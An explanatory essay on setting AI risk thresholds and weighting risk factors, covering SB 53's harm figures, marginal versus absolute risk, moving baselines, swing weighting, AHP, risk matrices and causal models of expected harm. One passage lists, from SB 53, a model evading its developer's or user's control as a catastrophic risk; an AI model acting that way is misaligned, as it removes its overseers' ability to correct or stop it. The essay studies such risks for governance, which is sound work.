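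The developer therefore sets its capability threshold at unaided intrusion. Before releasing a model with that ability, it requires safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of the added risk. The developer's staff can then test the next model for unaided intrusion without estimating the yearly chance of an attack again.

Likelihood matters in this calculation. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A developer who did the same here might have restricted the model that finds known flaws, since it too could contribute to a $1 billion attack.

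Under the proposal, companies can also use risk thresholds directly in decisions, as a check in case the capability thresholds are wrong or out of date. In both uses, risk thresholds should inform the decision but not determine it. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. It might also have to run further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the risk estimates if the capability brings large benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

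This flexibility lets a company set aside an inconvenient estimate for bad reasons as well as good ones, so it matters a great deal whether someone outside the product team has to agree. A strict rule, however, would increase the temptation to understate risks. To counter that temptation, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological weapon, they would each estimate how much a model helps with a different stage, from the idea to the release, so that no single person could steer the final figure. On present evidence, the flexible rule is the better choice, provided the company records its reasons each time it overrides an estimate.

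### Choosing the unit and the scope

A risk threshold needs a type of harm and a unit for counting it, such as deaths, injuries or dollars. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to count, while developing measures for others, such as discrimination and disinformation. Using the same unit for several risks helps a company divide its safety budget. If it counts both cyber and biological risks in expected deaths, it can see which one another million dollars would reduce more.

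A company can also set the limit on the likelihood of a dangerous event, such as a successful cyberattack, instead of on the resulting harm. This likelihood is usually easier to estimate than the harm, but an acceptable level is harder to choose because one attack may delay some emails and another may shut down a hospital.

Some dangers are hard to measure in units of harm. AI that automates AI research, for example, could worsen many risks without following any one path to harm. For this case, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring whether a new model breaks the trend in the rate of AI progress.

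SB 53 measures harm in two units, people and dollars. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to Anterola and colleagues. An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set the number of people at more than 100. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill has since reused the final figures, as reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

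These figures supply the severity half of a risk threshold, but SB 53 gives no number for how likely the harm must be. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 60 people is "material". The law requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the levels.

The next choice is which scenarios count. SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct by a model:

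- giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list doesn't seem to cover a criminal who directs a model through every step of a cyberattack, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. A company that copied the definition into its own policy would have the same gap.

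The number of scenarios a limit covers also affects how strict it should be. The United States used to limit expected casualties per rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from an explosion. Koessler and colleagues describe how it replaced these in 2016 with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The overall allowance hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million.

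But some launches would get a different result under the new rule. Suppose debris from a rocket is expected to cause 50 casualties per million launches, and each of the two other dangers is expected to cause 5. The rocket would have failed the old rule, which allowed 30 for each danger, but it passes the new one with a total of 60. A combined limit lets the operator accept more of one danger in return for less of another. An AI developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should also add them up. Three limits of 1 in 10,000 permit a total risk of about 3 in 10,000, which may be more than anyone intended to accept.

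Ziosi and colleagues point out that the scope must include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The form of release also matters, because a model may be more dangerous if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and remove its safeguards than if people can only use it through a monitored service.

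To define the time period a threshold covers, aviation regulators use flight-hours and nuclear regulators use reactor-years. A shorter period calls for a lower limit because less can go wrong in it. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is about 1 in 100 over ten years. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but warn that developing a biological weapon may take longer. A company that counted only harm in the first year after release would miss an attack that began that year and succeeded in the third.

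The area in which to count harm is easier to define for a power station than for an AI model. United States nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for the risk to individuals, and everyone within 50 miles for the risk to society. The water company could likewise count the homes it supplies. An AI developer with customers around the world may have to count harm anywhere, since a cyberattack planned in one country can hit a hospital in another.

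People can also disagree about whether an AI system caused a harm. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which the system caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues consider this test necessary but too broad by itself, because a widely used model contributes slightly to very many events. They give the example of a limit that covers only harms arising directly from the AI, which would include the victims of a criminal who uses the model but exclude workers who lose their jobs to it. SB 53 instead requires a material contribution to the harm.

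The but-for test can also be too narrow. Suppose a criminal uses one developer's chatbot to plan an attack and could have used a rival developer's equally well. The attack would have happened without the first chatbot, so its developer can deny having caused it. If the criminal had used the rival's chatbot instead, the rival could also have denied causing the attack.

Finally, the threshold can limit the risk to each person or the risk to society. Regulators in other industries usually define individual risk as a person's chance of dying, and societal risk as the chance that a single event kills a group of people. Suppose 100 million people use an AI medical adviser, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of dying from its mistakes. Each user's risk is small, but about ten users die each year. Now suppose another AI system runs a power grid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of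 a failure that kills 10,000 people. This system also causes an average of ten deaths a year.

A limit on societal risk could rule out the grid system, but the medical adviser might pass both individual and societal limits because its victims die one at a time. A limit on expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome times its harm, summed over all outcomes, would treat both systems equally. Any rule applied to one incident at a time can also miss harm that accumulates across incidents. A model that enabled 1,000 frauds of $2 million each in a year would cause $2 billion of losses without any incident approaching the $1 billion in SB 53. A company that cares about both disasters and accumulated small harms therefore needs at least two limits.

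### Absolute and marginal risk

The engineers estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that System A would make about 200 people ill. Suppose that staff running the plant by hand would have a 1 in 800 chance per year of causing the same accident. The absolute risk with System A is still 1 in 1,000 per year, but its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline, is negative, so switching it on would make the water slightly safer.

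Marginal risk makes the most sense for harms that already exist. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If a government allowed AI companies to operate only while cybercrime cost less than $1 billion a year, every company would be over the limit before releasing anything. If it set the limit at $600 billion, a model could add tens of billions of dollars in damage and still pass. A limit on the increase caused by AI avoids both problems. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so marginal risk and total risk are the same.

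Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, not as a percentage. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

To calculate the added harm from cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. They do this for every type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is estimated at $500 billion with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased all cybercrime by 0.5%, it would add between $0.5 billion and $5 billion a year. Under a limit of $1 billion, the model would pass if the baseline were $100 billion but fail if it were $500 billion.

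Some conclusions hold across the whole interval. In the paper's illustrative calculation, a model that can complete an entire simulated intrusion would add more than $1 billion of harm a year if offered to the public, even at the low end. To stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and warn against reading the percentage as precise. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

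### Competing baselines

A marginal limit also requires choosing a baseline from which to measure the added risk. The developer in the earlier example allows a model to add at most 10 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. Before AI, that chance was 20 in 10,000. Four models are now on the market, three from rivals and one from the developer, and each has added 8 in 10,000. The developer's new model would add another 8, bringing the total to 60 in 10,000.

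| Baseline | Baseline risk (in 10,000) | Added risk (in 10,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 20 | 40 | Fail |
| Rivals' current models only | 44 | 16 | Fail |
| All current models | 52 | 8 | Pass |
| All current models, plus an equivalent model expected from a rival | 60 | 0 | Pass |

The new model is the same in every row, so a company could pass or fail it by choosing the baseline. Published policies use different baselines. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares against a world without generative AI, according to Anterola and colleagues, while OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account. SB 53 sets a baseline for one narrow question. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The exclusion therefore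 doesn't cover information that is otherwise available only from a rival's foundation model.

The case for counting current models is that if criminals can already get similar help elsewhere, withholding the new model denies the public its benefits and adds hardly any safety. Comparing the new model with a world without AI is also harsh on a newcomer, because it holds them responsible for risks that other companies created.

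The case against is that the baseline rises with every release. The figures for the developer and its rivals came from this series:

| Release | Risk before (in 10,000) | Added by this release | Risk after | Added since the first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rival | 20 | 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 2. Developer | 28 | 8 | 36 | 16 |
| 3. Rival | 36 | 8 | 44 | 24 |
| 4. Rival | 44 | 8 | 52 | 32 |
| 5. Developer | 52 | 8 | 60 | 40 |

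All five releases meet the limit of 10, yet the yearly chance of an attack has tripled. A regulator who read the report on each release separately would see only small increases. Allowing a smaller increase per release would not help, because a developer could split one large improvement into several releases that each pass.

Counting models that rivals have not yet released makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Two companies could each excuse a dangerous release by citing the other's plans, when neither would have released its model first.

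This objection rules out a moving baseline as the only test, but marginal risk still has a use. Measuring from a baseline fixed at a given date, such as the risk before the first of these models, would capture the accumulated increase, but a limit of 10 would then stop the second release and every later one. It is better to limit both the increase from each release and the total risk. With a ceiling of 40 in 10,000 on the total, the first two releases would pass, but the third would fail because it would bring the total to 44. Its developer could then go ahead only with safeguards that halved the added risk, or after better defences had lowered the total.

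## Weighting factors by expert judgment and scoring rules

The water company has decided to limit illness from the water supply, but it has only four ratings for each of its two agents. Modelling how accidents happen and estimating the harm directly takes data and time, so many organisations instead ask experts to judge how much each factor matters, then use a formula to combine those judgments with the ratings into one score. In this example, the company lets an agent run if it scores 3.1 or less on the 1-to-5 scale.

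### What a weight means

The weights in a scoring rule set the trade-offs between factors. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off between two objectives as how much someone must gain on one to make up for achieving less on the other. If autonomy has a weight of 0.4 and generality 0.2, an agent that drops one step in autonomy and rises two steps in generality keeps the same score. Experts who would not accept that trade-off have chosen the wrong weights, however important they think autonomy is.

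The exchange also depends on the length of each scale. If the company replaced its five-point autonomy scale with a ten-point one and kept the old weights, the change from full supervision to none would add nine points instead of four. Autonomy would then count more than twice as much, even though nobody had judged it to be more important.

Weights should also depend on how much the available options differ on each factor. Under the UK Treasury's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. The guidance gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important to most buyers, but it should get a low weight if every car on the list is about equally safe.

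In theory, a factor with a wider range of outcomes should get a larger weight, other things being equal, but people do not seem to make this adjustment unprompted. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on ways of obtaining weights. When participants gave importance weights directly, the range made no difference to the weights. A company that asks its staff to rate the importance of autonomy out of ten will probably get weights with the same fault.

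### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids this fault by making experts compare changes instead of factors. Adapted to hazards, the procedure has five steps:

1. For each factor, the experts write down the least and most hazardous levels that a system could have.
2. They choose the factor where going from one end to the other would add the most hazard, and give that swing 100 points.
3. They compare every other swing with that one. A swing that adds half as much hazard gets 50 points.
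4. They divide each factor's points by the total, which gives weights that add up to one.
5. They multiply each system's ratings by the weights and add up the results.

The water company's experts use the full range from 1 to 5 for every factor. They decide that efficacy has the biggest swing, because an agent can poison people if it controls the chemical doses but not if it can only observe. They give efficacy 100 points, autonomy 60, generality 50 and goal complexity 40. Dividing each by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. System A, rated 4 for autonomy and efficacy and 2 for the other factors, scores 3.28 and fails. System B, rated 2 for autonomy and efficacy, 5 for goal complexity and 4 for generality, scores 2.88 and passes.

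If every agent on the market rated 3 or 4 for autonomy, that swing would cover only one step. Experts who valued the step at 15 points would cut autonomy's weight from 24% to 7%. They would also have to rescale the ratings so that 3 is the bottom of the scale and 4 is the top. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* calls for exceptional care in keeping weights and scores consistent. For a limit that will apply to future products, fixing the ends of each scale in advance is simplest, because a new agent then does not change the weights.

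The Treasury recommends doing this work in a facilitated workshop, where participants try to agree on each number and record any remaining disagreements. It rejects simple scoring and weighting for its "lack of transparency and objectivity". It accepts swing weighting only for narrowing a long list of options, and requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final choice.

A written record of the weights also lets outsiders challenge a decision. In the 1980s, analysts used multi-criteria methods to rank five possible sites for nuclear waste in the United States. The Department of Energy then announced it would investigate the sites ranked first, third and fifth. According to the manual, opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and a congressional investigation supported the analysis but found the department's decision process flawed. Ralph Keeney, one of the analysts, later checked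 whether the choice could be justified as a mix of different sites, but his new analysis still left out the fifth-ranked site.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, derives weights from comparisons of two factors at a time. As *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wang and Rangaiah, 2025) describes it, experts compare each pair on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance), where 3 means moderately and 5 strongly more important. If autonomy gets a 3 against goal complexity, goal complexity automatically gets 1/3 against autonomy. Four factors require six comparisons, and twelve would require 66.

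Here are the judgments of a second group of experts at the water company. Each number shows how much more important the factor on the left is than the factor at the top.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Generality | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

A common shortcut for finding the weights is to divide each number by its column total and then average each row. The autonomy row becomes 0.48, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.40, which averages 0.47. The other weights are 0.28 for efficacy, 0.16 for goal complexity and 0.10 for generality. The four weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding. Saaty's original method gives the same weights to two decimal places. It uses the table's principal eigenvector, a set of weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the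 table.

The next step is to check whether the judgments agree with each other. These experts said that autonomy matters twice as much as efficacy and efficacy twice as much as goal complexity. That implies a 4 for autonomy against goal complexity, but they gave it a 3. AHP measures such discrepancies with the principal eigenvalue, the number by which the table multiplies the eigenvector. It would be 4, the number of factors, if the judgments were perfectly consistent. Here it is about 4.03. The consistency index is (4.03 − 4) / (4 − 1), or about 0.01. Dividing this by 0.90, Saaty's average index for random tables with four factors, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.01. Saaty's rule accepts ratios up to 0.1.

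The judgments pass easily, but the company's decision depends on them completely:

| Weights | System A | System B | Result with a limit of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.00 | 3.25 | A passes, B fails |
| AHP | 3.49 | 2.67 | A fails, B passes |
| AHP, with the order of importance reversed | 2.51 | 3.77 | A passes, B fails |

The last row shows the weights from hypothetical experts who make the same six comparisons but rank generality first and autonomy last. Their consistency ratio is also 0.01. The ratio can reveal careless answers, but it cannot show which group of experts understands the hazard better. The score also does not measure illness, so weights derived from a causal model of harm are preferable where the company can build one.

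AHP can also have the same flaw as direct importance ratings, because experts usually judge whether one factor, such as autonomy, is more important than another, such as efficacy, with no mention of the factors' ranges. The company can fix this by having the experts compare full swings. They would judge how much more hazard an agent gains by going from 1 to 5 in autonomy than by going from 1 to 5 in efficacy.

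### Sums, products and worst ratings

All the scores so far are weighted sums, which let a good rating on one factor make up for a bad one on another. A weighted geometric mean raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A worst-rating rule uses only the most hazardous rating. With equal weights and the same limit of 3.1, the three rules lead to three different decisions.

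| Rule | System A | System B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.00 | 3.25 | A passes, B fails |
| Weighted geometric mean | 2.83 | 2.99 | Both pass |
| Worst rating | 4 | 5 | Both fail |

The geometric mean is the most lenient because high ratings are bad on the water company's scale, so the low ratings that pull the product down are the reassuring ones. Wang and Rangaiah recommend it for risk-averse uses, but they are describing scores where high is good. On that kind of scale, one very low score greatly lowers an option's product, and a zero rules the option out.

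Suppose an agent has one hazard rating of 5 and three of 1. Its weighted sum is 2.0 and its geometric mean is 1.5, so the geometric mean hides the bad factor more than the sum does. If the company converts the ratings to safety scores by subtracting each from 6, the agent has one score of 1 and three of 5. The ordinary average is then 4.0 and the geometric mean is 3.3, so the bad factor lowers the geometric mean more than the average. A geometric mean is therefore better for detecting a serious weakness only when it is applied to safety scores.

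The worst-rating rule never hides a bad factor, whether high or low numbers mean greater risk. However, it gives the same score to an agent with one rating of 5 and an agent with four ratings of 5, and a developer cannot improve the score by reducing any hazard except the worst one. The rule suits a screening step, where missing a dangerous system is much worse than giving a harmless one an extra review.

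### How recent AI tools combine ratings

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action an AI agent proposes, such as submitting a form, on dimensions such as consent and privacy, then combines the scores into a weighted sum scaled from 0 to 100. The weights can be equal or can depend on how many contexts a dimension applies to. The paper also suggests giving 50% to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to an industry and 10% to those specific to the action. Under its sample cut-offs, actions scoring below 30 are approved automatically and those scoring above 60 are sent to a person. The paper gives no evidence for any of these weights and no reason for either cut-off.

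In the paper's example, an agent wants to create an account on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent must confirm the email address and verify the user, but no one has to review the case. Consent has the highest risk score of the five dimensions, at 80. If all five have equal weights, doubling the weight on consent would raise the total to 62, and a person would have to review the case.

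An average can hide a serious problem, so Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread. For example, an action that scores 100 on one dimension and 10 on nine others has a total of 19 with equal weights, which is low enough for automatic approval. But their guidance is to review the outliers when a low total comes with a large spread, as it does here. An organisation that adopted only the cut-offs would approve the action without that review.

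*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a worst-rating rule. An assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does the top level on a separate autonomy scale. In one example, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is placed in the high-risk tier because it handles regulated data and so gets a 3 for data sensitivity.

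Liu and colleagues defend this rule. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards. They acknowledge that the rule may discourage useful products, and mention speech software that the British health service adopted despite its high-risk features. Their argument is a reasonable case for extra scrutiny, provided that the high tier leads to stronger controls rather than a ban.

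They give no comparable defence of their numerical cut-off between low and medium risk, an average rating of 1.5. The cut-off makes no difference, because an agent counts as low risk only if all its ratings are 1, which makes its average 1 too, and any rating of 2 is enough to make it medium risk.

The rule also relies on weights, which it builds into the definitions of the ratings. Long-term memory and irreversible actions are both rated 3, so a recipe assistant that remembers a user's allergies would be in the same tier as a surgical robot.

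One doubtful rating can decide the tier. ARC's scale assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but the paper's illustrative transaction agent, a type that makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 for authority to act and is rated medium risk. With a 3, it would be high risk. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation of their framework.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes a public dashboard that lets users set part of the weighting. The dashboard sorts 19 safety benchmarks into the four risk categories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and gives results for 18 models. Users adjust a slider to set how much a model's general capability counts against it. The result is a weighted geometric mean, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is the capability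 score, w is the weight set by the slider, and a higher result is safer.

For example, a capable model might score 85 for safety and 60 for capability, while a weaker one scores 60 and 20. The capable model leads by 85 to 60 when w is 0 but trails by 58 to 69 when w is 0.5, and the ranking switches when w is about one third. The paper does not argue for a particular value of w, or for the boundaries between its fifteen grades from F- to A+. An adjustable weight suits a public dashboard because readers can see how much the ranking depends on it, but a regulator would have to fix the weight before testing.

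The dashboard can also switch from average to worst-case results, which score each test question by the model's lowest result across several rewordings and simulated situations. This lowers the models' scores by 15 to 37 points. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36. Even the worst-case score is an average across questions, so a model could fail one question completely and still get a good grade.

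Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and the questions measured only how well people thought they understood. Still, the gap suggests that publishing the formula is not enough to prevent misreading.

Assessors can also weigh factors without a formula. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, has assessors examine six dimensions separately and then argue in writing about the conflicts between them. Publishing more about how a system works, for instance, may help people who want to attack it. Assessors may accept a remaining gap if it is within reasonable limits and they can plausibly show that such a conflict makes it unavoidable.

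This approach can take account of the setting, as Piorkowski and colleagues want a summary of AI risk to do. They also want the summary to show how each measure contributed to the result. A written argument can do both, but two assessors may reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A fixed formula would give them the same answer if they agreed on the ratings, but it would apply the same weights to a water plant and a charging station.

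### Arithmetic on ratings and risk matrices

Ratings from 1 to 5 show order, but adding them up treats every step as equal, and the company's decision can depend on that assumption. Suppose that, on autonomy, level 2 is almost as safe as level 1 and level 4 almost as dangerous as level 5, so that the five levels are worth 1, 1.2, 3, 4.8 and 5. The order and the ends of the scale are unchanged. With equal weights, however, System A now scores 3.2 and fails while System B scores 3.05 and passes, which is the opposite of the result from the original ratings.

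The usual reply is that experts can judge distances as well as order. In the Treasury's method, the worst option on a factor scores 0, the best scores 100, and participants decide whether a third option lies halfway between them or closer to one end. If those judgments are sound, the arithmetic is legitimate. This reply does not apply to a company that has only copied level numbers from a published framework into a spreadsheet.

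A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a level of risk to each combination of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A small example shows two of the errors he identified. In this matrix, likelihood is the yearly chance of an accident, and the risk score is the likelihood level times the severity level.

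| Level | Likelihood | People made ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below 100 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | Above 10% | Above 1,000 |

An accident with a 9% chance of making 900 people ill scores 4, the same as one with a 1.1% chance of making 110 people ill, although the expected number of illnesses is 81 in the first case and about 1 in the second. An accident with an 11% chance of making 110 people ill scores 6, so it ranks above the first accident even though its expected number of illnesses is only about 12.

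Cox also found that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. For example, a grid might split likelihood and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5, and rate a risk low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. A risk of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 is rated medium, for instance, while a risk of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 is rated low. Using the grid to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

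The example is artificial. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, also notes that the basic result on ranking errors assumes that likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread. For AI risks, the two may well be negatively correlated, since a chatbot makes trivial mistakes every day but hopefully almost never helps with a deadly attack.

These problems also occur outside grids. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that any method that sorts values into ranges can give the same rating to very different risks. The blog also cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po showing that people interpret verbal labels very differently, even with guidance on what they mean.

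People keep using matrices because they are simple and the alternatives need data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but notes that their supporters value them most when little or no data is available. Data on advanced AI is similarly scarce. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a standardised matrix for this kind of work, with some precautions. Its report card keeps the critical risk levels visible, and a dated log records the reasons behind each estimate.

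The arithmetic is still flawed when data is scarce. An assessor who can say that a likelihood lies between 1% and 10% can keep that range and multiply it by a range for severity, without converting either into a level. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments they contain, rather than rejecting them.

### Rank reversal and double counting

The full version of AHP also compares the systems with each other on each factor, which can produce a strange result called rank reversal. Each system's score on a factor is its share of the total points for that factor. System A has 4 of the 6 points for autonomy, so its score is two thirds. With equal weights, A's average score is 48.8% and B's is 51.2%, so B ranks as more hazardous.

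Now the company considers a third agent, System C, which rates 1 for autonomy and efficacy and 5 for goal complexity and generality. It takes a large share of the two factors on which B was ahead and a small share of the two on which A was ahead. The averages become 37.3% for A, 33.8% for B and 28.9% for C, so A now ranks as more hazardous than B, although neither system has changed.

Wang and Rangaiah list rank reversal as a limitation of weighted sums and products as well, because those methods often rescale scores against the best or worst option available. Rank reversal would be a serious flaw in a safety limit, since a competitor's new product could change whether an existing product passed. The company can avoid this by using AHP only to set the weights and rating every agent on the same fixed scale, as it did for A and B.

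Overlapping factors are harder to deal with. If the company adds a fifth factor, how rarely staff check the agent's work, its ratings will closely follow those for autonomy, so the company will be counting autonomy twice. If A is rated 4 and B is rated 2 on the new factor, and all factors have equal weight, A scores 3.2 and fails while B scores 3.0 and passes, which reverses both decisions.

Many AI frameworks are open to this mistake. Xia and colleagues found that many list questions or checks without considering how they depend on each other. The Treasury recommends criteria with no causal link between them. One warning sign is that an expert cannot score one factor without saying it depends on another. Correlation alone isn't a reason to drop a factor, because two separate hazards can occur together by chance. If two factors measure the same thing, the company should merge them or split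 one weight between them. The worst-rating rule doesn't have this problem, because repeating a rating cannot change the maximum.

### Finding the weights that would change the decision

Rough weights can still be useful. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* defends models whose weights are equal, intuitive or even random. It reports a typical finding from psychology that models predict more accurately than clinicians, although neither is very accurate. But researchers in those studies could compare predictions with outcomes. The water company has no record of accidents involving its agents, and both agents score close to the limit.

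It can instead use a sensitivity analysis to work out how far the weights would have to move to change the decision. The change can be small. In an example from the Treasury guidance, one option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. When the weight on one criterion rises from 50% to 60% and the weights on two others fall to compensate, the second option leads by 83 to 82.5.

System A rates 4 on autonomy and efficacy and 2 on the other factors, so its score is 2 + 2p, where p is the combined weight of autonomy and efficacy. The score exceeds 3.1 when p is above 55%. System B's score also depends on how the remaining weight is split between goal complexity, where it rates 5, and generality, where it rates 4.

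| Combined weight of autonomy and efficacy | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Passes | Fails |
| 45% to 55% | Passes | Depends on the other two weights |
| 55% to 63% | Fails | Depends on the other two weights |
| Above 63% | Fails | Passes |

Autonomy and efficacy together receive 50% of the weight under equal weights, 64% under the swing weights and 74% under the AHP weights. The two groups of experts disagree about which factor matters most, but A fails and B passes under both sets of weights. The company therefore doesn't need to settle that disagreement, but it does need a reason for rejecting equal weights, because A would pass under them. It should publish the table with its decision, so that a resident who would give autonomy and efficacy a combined weight of 50% can see that the result would be different.

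The company should test the ratings in the same way. If a second assessor gave System A a 3 for autonomy instead of a 4, its score under the AHP weights would fall from 3.49 to 3.02, and it would pass. If the assessor gave System B a 3 instead of a 2, its score would rise from 2.67 to 3.14, and it would fail. The swing weights give the same two reversals. Before its experts work further on the weights, the company should have someone independent check how closely staff supervise each agent.

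## Weighting factors with a causal model of harm

A causal model traces the steps by which one of the water company's two agents could make someone ill and gives each step a probability. It can therefore estimate illness, which the experts' scores of 3.28 and 2.88 for the agents do not measure. The weight of autonomy is then the number of extra illnesses that more autonomy would cause, so nobody has to decide how important autonomy is in general.

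The engineers' estimate of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident could have come from a model with three steps. System A sets a dangerous dose about once a year. Staff overlook one in 50 of these doses, and the laboratory misses one in 20 of the doses that staff overlook. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 in 1,000. An accident would make about 200 people ill, so the average would be 0.2 illnesses per year.

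If staff stopped supervising the agent, the laboratory would be the only safeguard left, and the average would rise to 10 illnesses per year. At another plant, where the laboratory misses only one dose in 1,000, the same change would raise the average from 0.004 to 0.2. Full autonomy adds 9.8 illnesses a year at the first plant and about 0.2 at the second, so no single weight for autonomy could be right for both.

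### The formula for expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often someone or something starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to the end, and how much harm results. For deliberate attacks, this becomes the calculation that Anterola and colleagues used for cybercrime:

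expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a type of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is then $20 million a year. With help from AI, the criminals make 1,200 attempts and 3% succeed, so expected harm rises to $36 million.

| | 2% succeed | 3% succeed |
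|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | $20 million | $30 million |
| 1,200 attempts | $24 million | $36 million |

The higher success rate alone would add $10 million, and the extra attempts alone would add $4 million. The remaining $2 million arises because the 200 extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

A scoring rule with fixed additive weights leaves out that $2 million. An analyst who studied each change separately might assign $10 million to each percentage point of success and $20,000 to each extra attempt. Adding up the changes this way gives a total of $34 million, which is close enough. But if a stronger model raised attempts to 2,000 and success to 6%, the weights would give $80 million when the true figure is $120 million. If better defences instead cut the success rate to 0.2%, the weights would overstate the harm from extra attempts, because each one would add only $2,000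 of expected harm rather than $20,000.

One can still calculate how much each factor contributed to a particular change. Attempts rose by a factor of 1.2 and the success rate by a factor of 1.5, for a total increase by a factor of 1.8. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which the success rate accounts for 69% of the increase and attempts for 31%. These percentages are weights of a kind, but they describe only one change from one starting point. If attempts next doubled while the success rate rose from 3% to 3.3%, attempts would account for 88% of the increase.

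### Combining the steps of an attack

An attack usually has several steps. If all of them must succeed, the analyst multiplies each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In the example, criminals might get into a company's network 20% of the time, spread through it unnoticed in 50% of those cases, and then do serious damage in 20% of those. The whole attack then succeeds 2% of the time. If AI helps only with getting in and raises that step to 30%, the attack succeeds 3% of the time.

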